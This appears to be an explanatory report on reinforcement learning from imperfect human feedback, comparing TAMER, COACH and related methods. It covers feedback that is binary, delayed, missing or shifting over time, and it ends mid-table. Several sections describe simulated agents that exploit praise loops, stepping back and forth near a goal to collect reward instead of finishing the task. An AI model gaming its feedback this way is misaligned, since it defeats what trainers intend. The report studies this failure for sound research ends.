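# Modelling imperfect human reward signals in reinforcement learning: binary, delayed, unreliable and fading feedback

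## Background: an agent, a distant reward and a person watching

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. It acts, receives a number as its reward and adjusts its behaviour. Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning adds a person, the trainer, who watches the agent while it learns and marks its actions as good or bad. This feedback helps most when the task's own reward comes late and rarely. But trainers react slowly, miss some of the agent's actions, sometimes press the wrong button and eventually leave, so much of the work in this field goes into algorithms that can still learn under those conditions.

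### States, actions and values

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) compared several learning algorithms in a maze of 8 by 8 squares, some of them walls. The agent starts five squares from the goal and moves one square north, east, south or west at a time. Each move gives a reward of −0.01, and reaching the goal adds 1. An episode (one attempt) ends at the goal or after 1,000 moves. A direct five-move route therefore gives a total reward of 0.95, while an agent that never finds the goal finishes with −10.

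The agent's state is its current situation, here its coordinates. Its actions are the four moves, and its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The environment reward is the reward that comes from the task itself rather than from the trainer. Agents usually count later rewards for less than immediate ones, multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each further step of waiting. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and later rewards count for more as γ approaches 1. With γ = 0.95, a goal reward that comes with the fifth move counts for 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, of its full value when the agent chooses its first move.

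That 0.81 is the kind of number a Q-function holds. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future environment reward, discounted in this way, after taking action a in state s. An agent with accurate estimates could walk straight to the goal by taking the highest-valued action in every square. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every move:

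Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the agent's new square, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The bracket is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on r and the highest estimate for an action at s′. The step size α, a small fraction, sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate. According to Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the estimates converge on the correct values as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes meet some standard conditions. Agents therefore commonly make occasional random moves. In the maze experiments, the probability of a random move began at 0.3 and fell to 0.1.

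The maze needs at most 256 estimates, four for each square, and a table can hold them. A video screen has far too many possible states for a table. A deep Q-network (DQN) instead uses a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs a value for every action, so it can estimate values for a state the agent has never met from similar ones. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that before 2013 researchers widely thought neural networks were too slow and too inaccurate for games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) then combined Q-learning with a network that worked directly on the screen images.

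Two additions keep the network's training stable. DQN stores its past moves in a replay memory and learns from random samples of them, which makes successive updates less similar and lets it reuse each experience many times. The later version that Sutton and Barto describe also uses a frozen copy of the network, refreshed at intervals, to calculate the maximum in the update, because otherwise every correction would shift its own target. Each addition improved play on the five games studied more closely, and the two together improved it greatly. Neither helps much when the reward is distant. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long-term planning, DQN played about as well as someone pressing buttons at random.

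### Why a reward at the end reaches the first move slowly

*Fill in the Blanks* (2025), a paper on speeding up Q-learning, describes a sparse reward as one that is zero for most states and actions and becomes non-zero only on success or failure. The maze's reward is effectively sparse. It is never zero, but the penalty of 0.01 is the same for good and bad moves, so only the reward at the goal gives the agent information about direction.

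Suppose, ignoring the cost for now, that α is 0.1, γ is 0.95, every estimate starts at zero, and the agent takes the same five-move route every time. The first success changes only the last move's estimate, from 0 to 0.1, because every earlier move led from one square worth nothing to another. On the second success, the fourth move's estimate rises to 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1, or 0.0095. The first move's estimate stays at zero until the fifth success, when it rises to about 0.000008, still far below its correct value of about 0.81. With the cost included, each update also lowers the estimate by about 0.001, over a hundred times more than the goal has added so far. For a while, a move that the agent has never tried looks better than the right one, because its estimate is still zero.

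A real learner varies its route. Sutton and Barto ran Q-learning in a maze of 47 squares whose shortest route takes 14 moves. The first episode lasted about 1,700 moves. Each later episode extended the learned part of the route by roughly one move, and the agent took about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal behaviour. They point out that Q-learning looks particularly poor here because it passes value back only one step at a time, and that methods that pass it back over several steps do better.

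The general difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action a reward belongs to. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that for methods like Q-learning, which correct each estimate using the next, the number of updates needed to remove the initial error grows exponentially with the number of steps between action and reward. An agent can instead wait until the episode ends and credit every move with the total reward. This avoids the chain of estimates, but each total then depends on chance in everything that happened after the move, so the agent has to average over many episodes. Arakawa and colleagues cite the exponential result as a main reason why robots need so many trials, and as a reason to involve a person.

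### What the trainer adds

A trainer who sees the agent step towards the goal can press "good" on the first move of the first episode, before the agent has ever reached the goal. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built the TAMER method ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement") on this observation. They argue that an attentive trainer considers where a move leads before judging it, so the agent has to match the judgement only to the last moment or so of behaviour, instead of to everything it has done since the start.

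A TAMER agent learns an H-function. H(s, a) is its prediction of the feedback that the trainer would give for action a in state s. The basic rule is to take the action with the highest predicted feedback:

chosen action in s = the a for which H(s, a) is largest

The rule does not use the environment reward. It also has no discounted sum of later feedback, so the discount factor is in effect zero. Learning H is ordinary supervised learning, in which the agent compares its prediction with the mark it received and adjusts the prediction. If it receives no mark, it changes nothing, because the trainer may have looked away or left. If marks are +1 for good and −1 for bad, an H-value of 0.8 means the agent expects the trainer to approve of the move nearly every time, whereas a Q-value of 0.8 is a forecast of reward from the maze itself.

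The predictions only have to rank the actions as the trainer would, so their sizes can be inaccurate. TAMER can also often do without random moves, because repeated negative feedback pushes an action's prediction below that of some alternative, which the agent then tries. This fails when the trainer does not know about the best action.

Knox and Stone tested the method with real people, at least a quarter of whom could not program. In the puzzle game Tetris, nine trainers each did two practice runs and then trained a new agent. These agents cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. The researchers' own Sarsa(λ) agent, which used a relative of Q-learning and learned from the score, reached about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Methods that search over whole policies learn nothing in their first 500 games but eventually clear hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than the trainers'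 agents did. Most trainers had stopped by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve their agents further. In the second task, Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The TAMER agents did better than a well-tuned Sarsa(λ) agent for the first five episodes and roughly tied with it after that.

A human trainer helps an agent learn quickly at first but may limit how well it eventually performs. Knox and Stone proposed relying on the person's feedback early in training and on the environment reward later. Deep TAMER (2018) used a deep neural network for the H-function, and DQN-TAMER keeps both an H-function and a Q-function.

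### Other ways for a person to help

A trainer can help in other ways besides marking single moves. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and sorted human input partly by whether the person intends to evaluate, instruct or describe. In the maze, a trainer could give a demonstration by taking the controls and walking to the goal. She could give a correction by replacing a move the agent has just made, such as "east, not north". She could give a comparison by watching recordings of two runs and picking the better one. Or she could press "bad" when the agent turns away from the goal.

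In this report, evaluative feedback means the last of these, a signal of how good or bad the agent's recent behaviour was that doesn't show what to do instead. Metz and colleagues use the term more broadly to include comparisons, which they call relative, as well as single marks, which they call absolute. Comparisons dominate the training of language models on human feedback. The practical difference for a trainer is that marking a live agent means keeping up with it, while recordings can be compared at any pace.

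A button press gives the agent much less information than a demonstration does. *Fill in the Blanks* turns a handful of successful demonstrations into value estimates for the states along the way, before the agent begins its own practice. But more people can give button-press feedback, and in more tasks. As Knox and Stone note, flying a helicopter takes an expert, and many robots have more moving parts than a simple control panel can handle, yet someone who could not do the task may still recognise when the agent does it well. Explicit advice can also be hard to give, because a trainer sometimes sees that a move went badly but cannot work out why.

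Evaluative feedback can also travel by different channels. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, distinguish three:

- Explicit feedback is a deliberate message to the agent, such as a button press or a simple "good".
- Implicit feedback comes through facial expression, body language or tone of voice.
- Intrinsic feedback comes from physiological signals, above all brain activity. When a person notices an error, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a negative peak 80 to 300 milliseconds later and a positive one at 200 to 500 milliseconds.

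Metz and colleagues class the physiological signals as implicit feedback. Their distinction may be the more useful one for the agent's designer, because a frown or a brain signal, unlike a button press, needs a statistical model to turn it into a value, and that model introduces errors of its own.

### The trainer that experiments assumed

When Arakawa and colleagues looked at earlier experiments, they found that researchers had sometimes assumed a very obliging trainer, one who gives precise numerical values, gives them without delay, does so at every step, and never leaves. They replaced this figure with a trainer who has five properties:

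- **Binary:** each piece of feedback is +1 or −1, good or bad, with nothing in between.
- **Delayed:** feedback arrives a varying number of steps after the action it concerns.
- **Stochastic:** the trainer responds to a given step only with some probability, p_feedback.
- **Unsustainable:** after a time step t_stop, the trainer gives no more feedback.
- **Natural reaction:** the agent has to infer the feedback from something like a facial expression, and may get its sign wrong.

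According to the 2018 study's own comparison, seven of nine earlier lines of work had already dealt with delay and eight with missing feedback. Only three had let the trainer leave, and two had used a face or a voice as the signal. The 2018 study was new in combining all five features.

The list omits a habit that Knox and Stone suspected but had not tested, which is that people raise their standards as an agent improves. A move praised in the first episode might earn no feedback, or a "bad", in the twentieth. COACH, an algorithm from 2017, assumes that feedback depends on the agent's current policy in this way, and it interprets the same button press differently from TAMER.

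## Choosing the form of the signal and deciding what it means

Before training begins, the agent's designer has to decide what signals the trainer can send and how the agent will interpret them. An agent can treat the same list of +1s and −1s as reward to accumulate, as judgements of single actions, or as information about whether it is improving, and each interpretation can produce quite different behaviour. The choice of interpretation is easy to overlook because the list looks like any other reward.

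### Buttons, repeated presses and sliders

A binary mark is the easiest signal for a trainer to give, because she only has to decide whether she approves of what she just saw and press one of two keys. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, evaluative feedback usually takes this form, partly because it is easier to build than a proper reward function. But if only one of four moves is right, a "bad" still leaves three candidates, and the agent may need three marks to learn what one demonstration would show. A "good" lets it stop searching. Binary marks also don't record degree, so a detour of one square and a step into a long dead end both get −1.

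In *CueLearner* (2025), the trainer picks from a short list of ways to improve the action. This is about as easy as pressing "good" or "bad", and it also gives the agent a direction to move in. But someone has to work out beforehand which options make sense for the task, whereas "good" and "bad" suit any task.

A trainer with two keys can show how strong their feedback is by pressing repeatedly, if the program adds up the presses. Knox and Stone (2014) used this scheme in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, telling participants that faster pressing meant stronger feedback but not what number each key stood for. The scheme needs no extra equipment, but repeated pressing takes time. The simulated robot in those experiments moved about every 0.8 seconds, so the last presses in a long burst could arrive after its next move. People also differ in how readily they tap a key, so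 three taps from one person may mean no more than one tap from another.

A slider lets the trainer give any value in one go. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, gave online participants a slider for training virtual dogs. It had five labelled points: a mild shock, a scolding, doing nothing, praise and a few treats. The dog took one step and then waited for an answer, which a live agent would not do. (GUIDE, a more recent system, collects a continuous rating while the agent keeps moving.)

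People made little use of the extra precision. On a scale from −1 to 1, 79% of their answers fell within 0.05 of a labelled point, and the researchers replaced the slider with five buttons for later experiments. The instructions described the scale as balanced, so a shock at −1 and a treat at +1 should cancel out. But when the researchers asked whether a dog would prefer one of each to nothing, 16 of 39 participants said yes, 16 said no and only seven saw no difference. An algorithm that adds and subtracts ratings assumes that equal and opposite ratings cancel out, and most of these participants did not agree.

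Graded feedback can still be useful, because a trainer who can say "much better" gives the agent information that a plain "good" doesn't. But that information is less precise than a decimal score makes it look, and how much it helps depends on how the algorithm uses it.

### Three readings of the same mark

The most familiar option is to treat a person's marks as reward, as if each +1 came from the task. The agent then looks for behaviour that brings in the most reward over time, using a discount factor above zero so that future reward counts. Q-learning can do this with only the source of the reward changed.

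TAMER treats a mark as a label on the action. Its H-function predicts the mark the trainer would give and ignores future marks. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on Advise, which also treats marks as labels on actions but uses them as evidence about which action is correct. Advise counts the "right" and "wrong" verdicts for each action in each state, then uses the difference between the two counts and an assumed rate of trainer accuracy to calculate the probability that the action is right. It multiplies these probabilities by those of the agent's own policy.

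COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) takes "good" to mean that the action was better than what the agent usually does. The same action can therefore deserve a "bad" once the agent usually does something better.

According to the survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central theoretical insight of this research is that human feedback is not a reward in the ordinary sense. A small calculation shows what goes wrong when an agent treats it as one.

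### An agent that collects praise

Suppose an agent stands five steps from the goal, the discount factor is 0.9, and only the trainer's marks count. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal and stays silent when the agent steps away. Walking straight to the goal is worth

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ = 4.10

after which the episode ends and the praise stops. Stepping forward and back for ever earns +1 on every other move, which is worth

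1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) = 5.26

So the agent gains by never arriving. It can do even better by walking four steps and then moving back and forth in front of the goal, for a total of 6.55. From the square next to the goal, entering is worth 1, while repeatedly stepping back and returning is worth 4.74. A final mark above 4.74 would make entering the better choice, but a single binary mark can't be that large.

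Enough criticism solves the problem. If every step away gets −1, the loop's value is only 1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … = 1/1.9, or 0.53, and the agent walks to the goal. But if the trainer praises every forward step and criticises fewer than about 71% of the backward ones, moving back and forth beside the goal earns more reward on average than entering it. A lower discount factor also helps. If the trainer stays silent on bad moves, entering the goal becomes the better choice once the factor falls below about 0.62. At zero, the setting TAMER uses, later praise has no influence.

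Knox and Stone call a loop like this a positive circuit, a sequence of moves that earns the agent more praise than criticism and returns it to where it began. Whether such loops matter in practice depends on how people give praise.

### How generously people mark

Human trainers give positive feedback freely. Knox and Stone reexamined 46 earlier training sessions, 27 in Tetris and 19 in Mountain Car. In 45 of them, the trainer gave more positive than negative feedback in total, and in the other the two were equal. Eight of the Tetris trainers had agents that could not clear even ten lines a game, and all eight still gave more positive than negative feedback. Knox and Stone also cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 16 of 18 trainers gave mostly positive feedback in the first quarter of the session, when the agents were generally at their worst.

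Earlier designers seem to have worked around the problem by discounting future reward heavily, without identifying the cause. When the reward comes from a program, the discount factor is rarely below 0.9. Knox and Stone found lower values in earlier projects that used human reward, such as 0.7, 0.75 and, for TAMER, zero. One project used 0.99, but its agent acted every five milliseconds, so a reward one second in the future counted for only 13% as much as an immediate one.

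In the first test, a new agent treated each of the 19 H-functions from the Mountain Car sessions as a reward function, at discount factors from 0 to 1. The agent trained for 4,000 episodes of up to 400 steps. At a discount factor of 1, it ended up with the worst possible score under all 19 trainers' H-functions, and at 0.99 under 18 of them. It was still learning, because under every H-function it collected more predicted praise per episode at a factor of 1 than at 0. However, these trainers had taught agents that tried to maximise only the next mark, and they might have marked differently if they had watched an agent going round in circles.

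In the next experiment, people therefore trained the agent live. Online participants taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each participant trained a robot with one of five discount factors: 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. A session ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or made 300 moves. Knox and Stone analysed 42 sessions, seven to ten for each factor. Success fell as the discount factor rose. Significantly fewer robots reached the goal all five times at 0.9 and at 1 than at 0, but the difference between 0.7 and 0 was not significant.

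The feedback of 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to criticism than any that did. Trainers noticed something was wrong and tried to adapt. At a discount factor of zero, all gave more praise than criticism, but at 0.99 and 1, most gave more criticism than praise. One trainer in the 0.9 group remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work.

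Constant criticism can teach an agent to reach a goal, because each extra step brings another penalty and reaching the goal ends the penalties. This works only if nothing else ends the episode. If the grid had a pit closer to the start than the goal is, a robot that received only criticism would do best to head for the pit.

### Letting the task continue after the goal

Knox and Stone also tried a continuing version of the task, in which the robot returns to the start when it reaches the goal and later marks still count towards the value of earlier moves. In the example above, an agent that keeps walking to the goal now earns +1 on every move, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, compared with 5.26 for the loop. In theory, the trainer's general positivity also stops mattering, because adding the same amount to every mark benefits all policies equally in a continuing task. In an episodic task,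 it benefits the longest-lasting behaviour most.

The result held with 107 trainers. Success rates were similarly high at all discount factors below 1 and highest at 0.99. Robots with high discount factors had also learned something about the goal itself. Eighteen of the 19 robots trained successfully at 0.99 could reach the goal from each of ten squares off the usual route. When the researchers blocked that route, nine of the 19 found another way, but none did at discount factors of 0.7 or below. An agent that considers only the next reward learns which moves the trainer approves of, so the trainer has to approve each one.

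However, the robot knew the map and recalculated the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per move, which is impossible in a large task. Knox and Stone therefore tested a planner that mostly updated squares near the robot, as Q-learning and many other methods do. It took an average of 272 moves to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for the full planner. Because marks are mostly positive and unvisited squares start at zero, the squares the robot has visited look better than the others, and it stays close to them. For current applications, Knox and Stone recommend learning from immediate marks only, and they leave the long-sighted approach to further research. That advice still seems sound for an agent that learns from a video screen with a neural network, at least for the part of the agent that handles the trainer's marks.

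### Incentive or message

The reward reading could still be right if people create these loops by accident and would remove them once they saw an agent exploiting them. Ho and colleagues tested this possibility with their virtual dogs, which had to follow a path to a house without entering the garden.

In the first experiment, 39 participants each rated 24 dogs, and each dog made one move. The ratings of 36 participants contained a loop that a praise-seeking dog could exploit. The researchers counted a loop through the garden only if the participant had also said that a dog would prefer that mixture of scolding and praise to nothing, so the finding does not depend on treating the slider as an exact scale. One six-step loop, up the path and back through the garden, earned an average of +1.20. In an early report on the same participants, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman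 and colleagues (2015) identified only one person whose ratings looked like those of someone setting incentives.

The participants also meant different things by a mark. The 2019 analysis found two large groups. One, with 15 people, rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, which suits an algorithm that reads feedback as labels. The other, with 16, praised a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path first and leaving the rest for later. TAMER would treat such praise as a sign that the move was correct, and could learn to pace up and down the path.

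In the most direct test, 180 people trained dogs that actually learned from their marks. Some dogs maximised praise, while others treated each mark as evidence about which behaviour the trainer wanted. All of the dogs learned to stay on the path, but people could teach the complete task only to those that treated marks as evidence. The praise-maximising dogs stayed outside collecting rewards, and their trainers did not respond by giving less praise for the intermediate steps. Ho and colleagues also showed with simulated teachers that every type of dog could learn the task from a suitable scheme of incentives, so the task itself did not cause the failure. The main result was the same when the dogs stopped making random moves. Ho and colleagues also ran a version with pictures of children in place of dogs.

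Knox and Stone saw more adaptation, since their trainers at least became more critical. The two groups used different tasks and controls, which may explain the difference. In both cases, though, people failed to turn their feedback into a workable set of incentives. *Punishment*, a separate study of how people influence one another, offers similar evidence. Its participants expected that a punishment that carried a message but imposed no cost on the recipient would be as effective as one that imposed a cost.

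### When the same behaviour earns different marks

TAMER and Advise avoid the loops by treating a mark as a message about the action. They also assume that the trainer's standards stay the same. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment designed to check that assumption.

Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step the participant rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50.

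The researchers fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. For two episodes each dog acted according to its description, and in the third every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of the third episode, when all participants saw the same behaviour.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the alright step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
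| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it improved on bad behaviour and criticised it otherwise. The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from each of the other two sets, which did not differ significantly from each other. Earlier researchers had noticed that people give less feedback as training goes on. Tiredness could explain that decline, but it can't easily explain why ratings of the same step changed from positive to negative.

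MacGlashan and colleagues regard this habit as useful. It lets a trainer praise a halfway solution, wait until the agent adopts it, and then start criticising it to push the agent further. The trainer can also praise less and less as the agent improves, which saves effort. An algorithm can benefit from these strategies only if it interprets the feedback as a comparison.

### The advantage function and diminishing praise

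Reinforcement learning already had a quantity that behaves in this way. Write π(s, a) for the probability that the agent's current policy picks action a in state s. Let Qπ(s, a) be the expected discounted reward if the agent takes a now and follows its current policy afterwards. The value of the state, Vπ(s), is the average of these Q-values, weighted by how often the agent picks each action. The advantage is the difference between the two:

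Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

It is positive for an action that is better than the agent's usual behaviour in that state and negative for one that is worse.

If praise reflects a move's advantage, it diminishes as the agent learns to choose the right move. Suppose a state has a right move with a Q-value of 1 and a wrong move with a Q-value of 0, and the agent chooses the right one with probability p. The state's value is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, so the right move has an advantage of 1 − p and the wrong move has an advantage of −p.

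| Chance of the right move | Advantage of the right move | Advantage of the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |

As the agent learns to choose the right move, praise for that move shrinks to zero and criticism for a mistake grows. If p is the probability of choosing the right move, the average advantage over the agent's own choices is always zero: p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−p) = 0. An agent whose feedback matched the advantage exactly would therefore gain nothing, on average, from repeating a habitual loop of actions.

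Feedback on a move can change from praise to criticism only if there are at least three options. Suppose a poor move is worth 0, a fair one 0.5 and the best one 1. The fair move has an advantage of about +0.5 when the agent nearly always makes the poor move, and about −0.5 once it nearly always makes the best one. In the dog experiment, ratings differed in the same way after bad and good behaviour.

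The advantage function only partly matches people's feedback, and it predicts the direction of that feedback more reliably than its size. For a dog that always takes the alright route, taking it again is neither better nor worse than usual, so its advantage is zero, but participants gave it −18.3. They may have been judging it partly against the instruction to be as fast as possible, or have lost patience with a dog that had ignored them for two episodes. Praise also fades less than the formula predicts. In one of Ho and colleagues' experiments, a dog completed the task perfectly for seven days in a row. Ratings for its correct intermediate steps fell steadily but were still around +0.4 the following day, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

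### The COACH update

COACH has neither an H-function nor a Q-function. It adjusts the policy directly after each mark:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the step size and f is the trainer's feedback. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the agent more likely to take action a in state s. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction and negative feedback moves it in the opposite direction. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for how often the agent takes each action. An action it takes nine times out of ten gets nine times as many updates as one it takes once in ten, so the division makes each of those updates smaller. The formula comes from actor-critic methods, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic, which in COACH is the human trainer, evaluates them.

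MacGlashan and colleagues show that the method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve, if the average feedback for each action satisfies

average f = Qπ(s, a) − v(s)

where v(s) can be any quantity that depends on the state alone. Choosing v(s) = Vπ(s) gives the advantage. The term makes no difference to where the policy is heading, because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to one. Making one action more likely makes others less likely, so an equal bonus on every action cancels out on average.

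This condition is hard to meet exactly, because a trainer would have to know the agent's policy, and in reality she has to estimate it by watching. People judge an agent's ability fairly well, but they are worse at judging its improvement, which matters more for a comparison. In the first of Ho and colleagues' experiments with an improving dog, ratings of the dog's ability correlated at 0.95 with its true probability of choosing a best move, while ratings of its improvement correlated at only 0.44 with the true changes.

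Binary marks add another difficulty. In the three-move example, an agent that has settled on the best move should get −1 for the poor move and −0.5 for the fair one, but a trainer with two buttons gives −1 for both. The condition concerns averages, so she could still satisfy it by pressing the button less often after the fair move, but she probably wouldn't get the proportions right. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, use COACH with a neural network and accept only −1, 0 or 1. They point out that feedback then gives only the direction of the update. The convergence result is a reason to choose this design, but it doesn't guarantee convergence with a real trainer.

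### The robot that stopped staying

MacGlashan and colleagues then compared COACH with TAMER on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action from its camera image every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it using a game controller with buttons for +1, +4 and −1. The +4 button also credited a much longer stretch of past behaviour. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, COACH applied each feedback signal to the action from six steps earlier.

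The trainer taught five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, and COACH learned each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones: following the ball, hiding from it, and approaching it when it was far away but backing off when it was near. It failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. In one, the robot had to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, and by the time it had learned about the cylinder, it had forgotten some of its training on the ball.

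The researchers isolated the problem with a simple case. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. They first rewarded it for staying near the ball by pressing the reward button several times in quick succession, and TAMER added the presses together. They then trained it to drive forward when only the cylinder was in view. Finally, they put both objects in view. The robot correctly stayed still, the trainer pressed the reward button once, and the robot drove forward.

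For example, suppose the burst had raised H for staying to 5, while H for driving forward was 3. TAMER treats a single press as evidence that staying is worth 1, so it lowers its prediction from 5 towards 1. Once the prediction falls below 3, driving forward has the higher H, and the trainer has discouraged the action they meant to encourage. In COACH, any positive mark, however small, makes the action more likely.

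This is good evidence of a fault in TAMER but a limited comparison of the two methods, because the only trainer was one of COACH's designers, who deliberately used the strategies that COACH supports. The fault also depends on the form of the signal. If an action can receive only a single +1 or −1, and H never exceeds 1, praise can't lower a prediction. Summing several presses lets the trainer vary the strength of the feedback, but it also means that praise weaker than TAMER predicted will lower the prediction.

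### Testing COACH with other kinds of marks

Trainers differ, so an algorithm should handle more than one style of feedback. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) examined COACH with three idealised trainers: one gives the task's immediate reward for each action, another gives 1 for a correct action and 0 for an incorrect one, and the third gives the advantage. The researchers accept the original convergence argument for advantage feedback but find that COACH can settle on a poor policy with the other two types.

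However, COACH leaves out the discount factor. In their example, an agent can go left for a reward of 4 and then 10 on the next step, or right for 10 at once. Going left is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, since 4 + 10 × 0.6 = 10. COACH's updates favour going left whatever the discount factor, as if it were 1. Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, and they prove that it converges under all three kinds of feedback.

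The proof for correct-or-incorrect marks relies on the assumption that an agent following the trainer's wishes keeps collecting 1s for ever, which is true only if reaching the goal does not end the episode. If it does, giving 1 for right and 0 for wrong leads to the problem in the example above, where the agent earns 5.26 for stepping back and forth and 4.10 for reaching the goal. Shah and colleagues nevertheless report that E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of marks in a simulated 10-by-10 grid. This may be because imperfect learners don't always find the back-and-forth loop. In Knox and Stone's grid with a pit, the less thorough planner reached the goal more reliably than the near-perfect one when the task was episodic.

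TAMER did badly in the same simulations when the marks were immediate rewards, as expected of an agent that never looks ahead. It also had difficulty with advantage marks, although in principle it should choose correctly if its predictions are up to date. Vπ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so the action with the largest advantage also has the highest value. Shah and colleagues leave open whether TAMER can update its predictions quickly enough.

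The three-move example suggests how it could fail. Suppose the agent tries the fair move early and gets +0.5, then discovers the best move and adopts it. As praise for the best move shrinks towards zero, so does H for that move, while H for the fair move stays at 0.5 because the agent has not tried it since. The agent goes back to the fair move until new criticism lowers its H. Giving recent marks more weight, as Knox and Stone advise, doesn't help with an action that has no recent marks.

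Binary feedback changes this problem but doesn't remove it. A trainer with two buttons can't gradually reduce her praise, so she eventually stops pressing. TAMER does not update on silence, so H for the best move stays near 1. But H for the fair move may also still be near 1, because the trainer praised that move when it was an improvement. The agent then can't tell the two moves apart until she presses "bad" for the fair move, which she used to call good.

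## Matching delayed feedback to the right action

TAMER and COACH treat a "good" differently, but both must match it to the right action. By the time a trainer has seen a move, judged it and pressed a key, the agent has usually taken other actions. The TurtleBot takes a step every 33 milliseconds, so if the trainer takes 0.8 seconds to respond, her feedback arrives 24 actions late.

### Where the lag comes from

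Part of the lag is reaction time, but thinking can take much longer. In *Comparing end-effector position and joint angle feedback for online robotic limb tracking*, people copied the movements of a robot arm that they could follow only through vibrations, and they started about 1.5 seconds after the arm did. The researchers attributed less than 0.1 seconds of this delay to producing and sensing the signal, and about 0.3 seconds to reaction time. People probably spent the remaining 1.1 seconds or so working out what the vibrations meant.

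The controls add time too. People who labelled images by clicking one of ten words typically took 1 to 2 seconds per image. According to *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026), finding the word and moving the mouse plausibly account for about a second of that. A trainer with a finger on each of two keys avoids most of this delay.

What remains varies from one mark to the next. Arakawa and colleagues expect the delay to depend on the trainer's concentration and on how complicated the situation is. Psychologists often describe the effect of difficulty with a drift-diffusion model, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies one to people comparing two responses to a prompt. A running tally starts at zero and wanders randomly, with a steady drift towards the better response. The speed of the drift is the difference d between the two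 responses' values, and the person decides when the tally reaches +½ or −½. The average decision time is then

tanh(d/2) / (2d)

This comes to 0.25 time units when the responses are almost equally good and 0.12 when d is 4, so a close decision takes about twice as long. If trainers judge moves in the same way, they mark borderline moves later than obvious mistakes, and the delay indicates how strongly they feel. The 2026 paper uses response times in this way, whereas TAMER and COACH only try to correct for the delay.

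Trainers also wait on purpose. When Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, had people train an agent to play a bowling game, the trainers tended to hold back their feedback until they saw how many pins fell, usually 2 to 4 seconds after the actions that mattered. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, noticed that people supervising simulated cars sometimes saw a car slowly going wrong and waited to see whether it would recover. The researchers expect more of this waiting as the car improves and people come to trust it, so the lag may grow during training.

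The lag can even be negative. Someone who sees a robot rushing towards a glass jar has to take over before the robot hits it. *MILE* (2025), a method for learning from such takeovers, therefore models what the person thinks the robot is about to do. A trainer who presses "bad" as the agent heads for a wall may likewise be judging a move the agent has not made yet. TAMER and COACH cannot represent this, because they assign feedback only to past actions.

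### How far back published systems look

Designers have chosen very different delays, partly because their tasks run at different speeds.

| Method and task | Time per action | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER, Mountain Car | 0.15 s | 0.2 to 0.6 s, all equally likely |
| COACH, TurtleBot | 0.033 s | 6 actions, or about 0.2 s |
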